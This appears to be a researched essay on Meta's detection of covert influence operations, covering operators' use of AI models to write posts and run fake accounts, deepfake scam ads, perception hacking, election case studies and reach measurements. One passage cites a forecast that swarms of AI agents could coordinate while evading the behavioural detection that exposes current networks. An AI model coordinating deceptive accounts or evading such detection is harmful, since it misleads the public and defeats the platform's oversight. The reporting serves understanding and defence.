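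Pakistan's military public relations wing used AI at an earlier stage of the kill chain, to identify potential targets, according to the March 2026 report. Its operators also used AI to write in English and Urdu and to create video "journalists" for a campaign aimed at Pakistanis. They still stole photographs of people in Balochi dress for some of their profiles. Meta began investigating after another company shared information.

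Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had described a bigger change in April 2025. A commercial operation had used Claude both to write comments and to decide when more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X should like, share or comment on posts. Nimmo and colleagues had expected coordinating accounts to be one of three activities that would expose operators, however good their content became. None of the operation's posts went viral, but the fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones.

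Meta maintains that behavioral detection still works, and points out that it found the networks in its August 2026 report through behavior, technical signals and links between accounts. These findings show that AI does not always defeat detection, but not how often it does, because a network that AI had helped to escape would not be in the report.

The company has become more cautious about the future. It wrote in August that defenders' advantage is real "but likely not indefinite", and that the development to prepare for is AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks on their own. It had not yet seen operators use them extensively. Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that groups of such agents could keep separate identities, adapt to the people they talk to and coordinate without the repetition that exposes today's networks.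 This is a forecast, but most of the individual abilities it depends on already exist.

Russian operators have found a way to avoid leaving many of the usual traces, and it doesn't require AI. In the December 2025 report, Meta described their growing use of local freelancers in Africa, many of whom probably did not know who was paying them. The freelancers had real accounts and knew the local audience, so the operators had much less to acquire or disguise. One such network had 70 Pages with about 621,400 followers and spent about $107,300 on ads. Investigators connected the people running it through nearly identical ads posted within two days of one another and shared odd spellings, such as "fr@nce", used to avoid filters.

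Meta's definition of CIB has since changed slightly to match. It now refers to networks that mislead people using "false identities", whereas the 2023 wording required fake accounts to be central. In the freelancers' case, Meta also cited their attempts to get around the rules on political ads and their use of fake accounts to return after takedowns.

### Cheap material and scarce audiences

The best outside evidence on what AI adds to a real operation comes from DCWeekly, a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators had been copying articles from elsewhere, and in September 2023 they began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the change. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the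 newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

So the operators got more material without an obvious loss of quality, but the study does not show that more people read it. DCWeekly did reach an important audience once, when members of the US Congress repeated a false story it had helped spread about Zelensky buying two yachts. AI may have made the site look more like a working newspaper, but the story spread because influential people wanted to use it, much as Nimmo and colleagues had feared.

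Experiments leave little doubt that AI text can persuade. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) asked Americans whether they agreed with claims from real covert propaganda. About 24 percent agreed without reading anything, 47 percent after reading the original propaganda, and almost 44 percent after reading an article by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Models have improved a great deal since then. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to chatbots about political issues, and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

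In both experiments the researchers supplied the audience, but an operator has to find one. That is the part of the 2023 argument that has held up best. The networks in the August 2026 report all used AI, but their followings ranged from a few hundred accounts for the Burke Institute to about 248,000 for the Israeli operation's Instagram accounts. Meta did not say how many of the 248,000 were real people. Something other than AI must explain most of that range. Still, an operator who can publish at low cost can try many more stories, and needs only one of them to reach a member of Congress.

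### Fraud and celebrity deepfakes

Gleicher's recent statements are mostly about fraud, which his job now covers. At an anti-scam summit in Brussels in June 2024, he gave a keynote on how scammers were changing their methods (Rogers, 2024, *Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta*). When Meta and other companies signed an anti-scam accord in Vienna in March 2026, he said that scammers "exploit gaps between companies and platforms" and called for a collective response. His statement, in Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), did not mention AI.

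His colleagues have also applied the argument about behavior to scams. Agranovich told journalists in February 2025 that relying on patterns of behavior and technical signals made Meta's detection "somewhat more resilient to generative AI", as SpaceDaily reported. But a convincing fake helps a scammer more than an influence operator, because a scam can be profitable even if only a handful of people believe it. AI translation removes the clumsy phrasing that used to make victims suspicious, and face-swapping software lets a scammer appear on a video call as someone else.

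Scammers can also buy, through ads, the audience that influence operators struggle to build. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 63 scam advertisers that together spent $49 million on Facebook and Instagram, according to AFP's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025). They used deepfakes of politicians, including Donald Trump, to offer fake government benefits, often to older people. In October 2026, the investor Mark Cuban complained that deepfakes on Facebook were promoting fake diabetes treatments, according to Puri's *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Allowing AI Deepfake Scams* (2026).

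Meta earns money from these ads until it removes them, which gives it a conflict of interest that it doesn't have with content like STOIC's comments. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* summarizes a Reuters investigation, which found that Meta had projected about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the true number was lower because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he would not give a new one, according to Horwitz and Tham (2025).

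Meta has had some success against celebrity deepfakes. It compares faces in suspicious ads with those of about 500,000 public figures, which in testing more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it caught. User reports of such ads, as a share of all ad views, fell by 22 percent in the first half of 2025. Over the whole year, Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads of all kinds, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them.

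Meta has promised that verified advertisers will account for 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent in March. Verification checks who is paying for an ad, so it does not require Meta to recognize a deepfake.

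## Perception hacking, public reporting and cooperation

Some operators claim to have an audience instead of building one, which Gleicher calls perception hacking. He told reporters in October 2020 that instead of breaking into a voter database or running a large campaign, "you just play on everyone's fear that it exists" (Reuters, 2020).

Unlike an ordinary influence operation, which fails if nobody sees its posts, a perception hack needs hardly any posts, as long as other people repeat the claim that the operation is large. Peterson (2022), in *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'*, quotes Gleicher's colleague David Agranovich, who expected operators to seek attention from "other people talking about how effective they were".

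Like perception hacking, the "liar's dividend" depends on public fear of manipulation. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term for the benefit someone gets from dismissing a real recording as fake. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump said that a genuine photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. Perception hackers instead use the fear to take credit for manipulation that didn't happen.

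Facebook thought perception hacks were increasing because companies and governments had become better at removing networks before they had much impact, according to Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020). That may be right, but boasting about their influence takes operators little effort, so they might have tried it anyway.

### Two American elections

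On November 4, 2018, two days before the midterm elections, the FBI told Facebook about accounts it believed had foreign links. Facebook blocked more than 100 of them within hours and announced this before election day. In *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns*, Gleicher (2018) gave the final count as 36 Facebook accounts, six Pages and 99 Instagram accounts. About 1.25 million people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and roughly half of these followers were in the United States.

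Many of the accounts were fan pages. One devoted to the comedian John Oliver had over 95,000 followers, according to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*. Other accounts took opposite sides on gun control or feminism. Some posts carried the watermarks of known Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts or contained mistakes typical of Russian speakers, which DFRLab treated as clues rather than proof.

On election day, a website claiming to belong to the IRA published a list of Instagram accounts that it said it had created. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the site claimed to run over 90. Facebook had already blocked most of the listed accounts, and it then blocked the rest. Whoever wrote the list seems to have had inside knowledge of the operation, since it included accounts that Facebook had not yet blocked. The Russians also falsely claimed to control the outcome of the election, and the accurate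 list probably made that claim easier to believe.

That November, Gleicher wrote that the accounts might be connected to the IRA, but that Facebook was not best placed to say so definitively. He added that trolls have an incentive to exaggerate. In his June 2020 testimony, he described the same accounts as "linked to" the IRA, without explaining what had made him more certain. His earlier caution was sensible, because accepting the website's claim would have helped the people behind it.

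In the second case, in October 2020, Iranian operators posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, emailed voters and claimed to have hacked US voting systems. They also tried to spread the claim through one fake Facebook account. After a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed the account and found others that had been largely inactive since May 2019. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Gleicher (2020) lists 12 Facebook accounts, six Pages and 11 Instagram accounts in all. The older ones had mostly targeted Israel with stories such as an alleged massacre at the Eurovision Song Contest. About 120 accounts followed the Pages.

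Gleicher called the hacking claims unsubstantiated. US prosecutors later alleged that the group had downloaded data on more than 100,000 voters from one state's website. That is a real intrusion, but voter records are separate from the systems that count votes.

### Boasts about new technology

Firms that sell influence operations have a commercial reason to exaggerate. In the 2023 report that Gleicher co-signed, Nimmo and colleagues write that these firms buy fake engagement to make their posts look popular, and advertise the latest technology without evidence that it works. Generative AI suits this sales pitch because a firm can charge for a thousand AI personas whether or not anyone reads their posts. Journalists who repeat the number give the firm free advertising.

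Operators can also use AI to fake evidence for their boasts. Nimmo and colleagues warned that operators who claim to hold hacked material can force their targets to prove a negative, and that AI-made documents or recordings would make that proof harder. They had not seen any known covert operation use AI in this way. In 2020, without using AI, the Iranian operators circulated a video that pretended to show someone hacking voter websites.

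Defenders can add to the problem by constantly warning that any recording might be a deepfake. People may then start to doubt genuine recordings and be more likely to believe a liar who dismisses one as fake. The 2023 report similarly says that real political groups that accuse their opponents of foreign interference without evidence can damage trust in elections as much as a perception hack does. A warning about AI is less likely to damage trust if it names an operation and includes how many people saw it.

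### Saying what has not been found

Nimmo and colleagues propose "fact-based, routine and predictable threat reporting" as the remedy. If a company publishes only in emergencies, every report causes alarm, but a regular schedule lets it also report when it has found nothing.

At the June 2020 hearing, Gleicher told Adam Schiff that Facebook had not seen foreign governments use coordinated inauthentic behavior to target voting in the United States, or foreign actors use it around that summer's protests, according to Rev's transcript. He said Facebook had seen fraudsters trying to sell protesters T-shirts that did not exist.

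A statement that no influence operation has been found can go out of date quickly. In August 2022, a Meta spokesperson told reporters the company had not seen any network specifically targeting the November midterms. The next month, Meta exposed a Chinese operation that had initially focused on US domestic politics. Readers therefore need frequent updates, but Meta has gone from publishing reports monthly in 2020 to quarterly in 2022 and now twice a year.

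Nimmo and colleagues also want people to check whether an operation reached a real audience before they worry about it. They point to the scale that OpenAI used in 2024 to rate the operations it had caught. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, divides operations into six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
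| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, using evidence that others can check. The scale does not measure audience size, so an operation that millions of people see on Instagram stays in Category Two unless it spreads to another platform or someone prominent picks it up.

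The scale also gives an odd result for perception hacking. The Proud Boys emails made national news, and the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI held a press conference about them. That puts the operation in at least Category Four, and arguably Six, largely because officials were trying to reassure voters.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a different objection, that the scale works for operations meant to go viral but not for those that use AI to build relationships with individuals or become part of a community. Anthropic had made the same point about the commercial operation it described in April 2025.

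### How small were the networks?

In his October 2020 post, Gleicher urged readers to see these campaigns as "small and ineffective". Meta held the data needed to check this conclusion and also has an interest in it, since large operations would suggest that the company had failed to protect its users.

Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) later used some of that data in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* to count how many American adults had seen posts from 49 networks that Meta removed, instead of estimating this from follower counts. Gleicher was right about the Iranian network, whose posts reached three people.

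His post also covered a network run from Mexico and Venezuela, with about 54,500 followers on Instagram. He said Facebook had caught it before it could build its audience. Appel and colleagues found that 2.8 million American adults had seen its posts, so follower counts can badly understate reach. Those people did not necessarily see propaganda, because much of what the network posted was harmless, including a video of a French bulldog meeting a puppy.

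The network with the largest audience was run by Rally Forge, the American marketing firm that had recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters. It reached 13.4 million people on Facebook. Only 1.3 million of them saw its posts directly from its accounts. Most saw them because users with no connection to the firm had shared them.

The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, about 15 percent of the platform's adult users in the United States. Yet among study participants who saw this material in the weeks before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed. Whether the networks were small depends on which of these numbers matters more. Appel and colleagues could not establish how the posts affected people's beliefs, so it is still unknown whether the networks were ineffective.

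The study also showed that Meta's public reports left out many of the networks with the most viewers. Thirty-six of the 49 networks were mainly trying to make money, often by using political posts to draw people to websites with ads. These 36 reached 27.7 million Facebook users, compared with 15.3 million for the networks Meta classed as coordinated inauthentic behavior. Meta announces takedowns for coordinated inauthentic behavior but often doesn't announce others.

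Meta supplied all the data and employed some of the researchers, including Nimmo, although academics had the final say over the paper. The academics could not check whether the data was complete, and Meta had not kept all of it. Still, the paper contradicts Meta's own account of one network, so it is hard to dismiss as public relations.

Reports can also spread the fear they are meant to calm. A week before the 2020 election, Gleicher announced a network that almost no American had seen. This was probably the right decision, because the emails were already news and his figures showed how little the operators had achieved on Facebook. The argument for publicity is weaker when a network is small and nobody has heard of it, and the announcement could then wait for the next regular report.

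### What each partner can see

The FBI's tips were essential in both elections because much of the activity happened outside Facebook. The company could connect accounts through technical signals and behavior, but it could not see who had sent an email or paid an operator. Gleicher told Frontline in 2018 that governments were also best placed to understand a foreign state's intentions. Governments can also punish people, whereas Facebook can only ban them.

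Outside researchers sometimes find an operation first. FireEye's tip in July 2018 led Facebook to a network from Iran. Other technology companies can warn that an operation has moved between their services and Facebook.

Journalists can interview the people involved in an influence operation. In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a network in which people in Ghana and Nigeria posted about race for American audiences, on behalf of people linked to the IRA. CNN reporters had gone to Ghana and interviewed some of them. When Terri Sewell asked how Facebook could find such operations sooner, Gleicher called this reporting "incredibly powerful" and said that platforms needed close ties with journalists. He described hiring local people as a return to Russian methods of the 1960s through the 1980s. When an operation uses local recruits, as with the African freelancers of 2025, interviews may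 reveal more than account data.

By 2020, Facebook, Twitter and Google were meeting the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security every month to discuss threats. Facebook also told law enforcement about each takedown. Gleicher wanted clearer laws so that Facebook could share more with researchers.

The other companies saw different obstacles. Richard Salgado of Google said the main problem was classified information, which intelligence agencies struggled to share. Nick Pickles of Twitter pointed out that privacy law may require a company to delete data before anyone realizes it came from a state-backed operation.

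### The pause and the closures

In November 2023, Nimmo and colleagues reported that in July the US government had stopped sharing information about foreign election interference. They noted that before the 2020 election, tips from US law enforcement had led Meta to three operations, from Russia, Mexico and Iran.

The pause began in July 2023, the same month a federal judge in Louisiana barred several agencies from urging platforms to take down protected speech. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals had sued the Biden administration and argued that officials had pressured platforms to remove lawful posts about Covid-19, elections and other subjects. The judge's order, issued on July 4, made an exception for warnings about foreign attempts to influence elections, but the government stopped giving those warnings as well.

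The Supreme Court suspended the restrictions that October. In June 2024 it ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the officials were likely to harm them in the future. It did not decide when persuading a platform becomes unlawful pressure. By then the FBI had resumed some of its contacts with the companies.

The next administration closed much of what remained. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which Gleicher had named as a partner in 2018. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave, and in April the State Department shut its office for countering foreign disinformation.

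Outside researchers also lost staff and tools. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had published an analysis of Rally Forge in 2020, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. That August, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement is open only to approved researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

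Companies still share leads with one another, as they did in the 2026 case of the Pakistani military's network. But those leads usually come from what a company sees on its own service, and companies cannot obtain the intelligence or compel the testimony that a government can. Gleicher's call for cooperation in 2026 was about scams.
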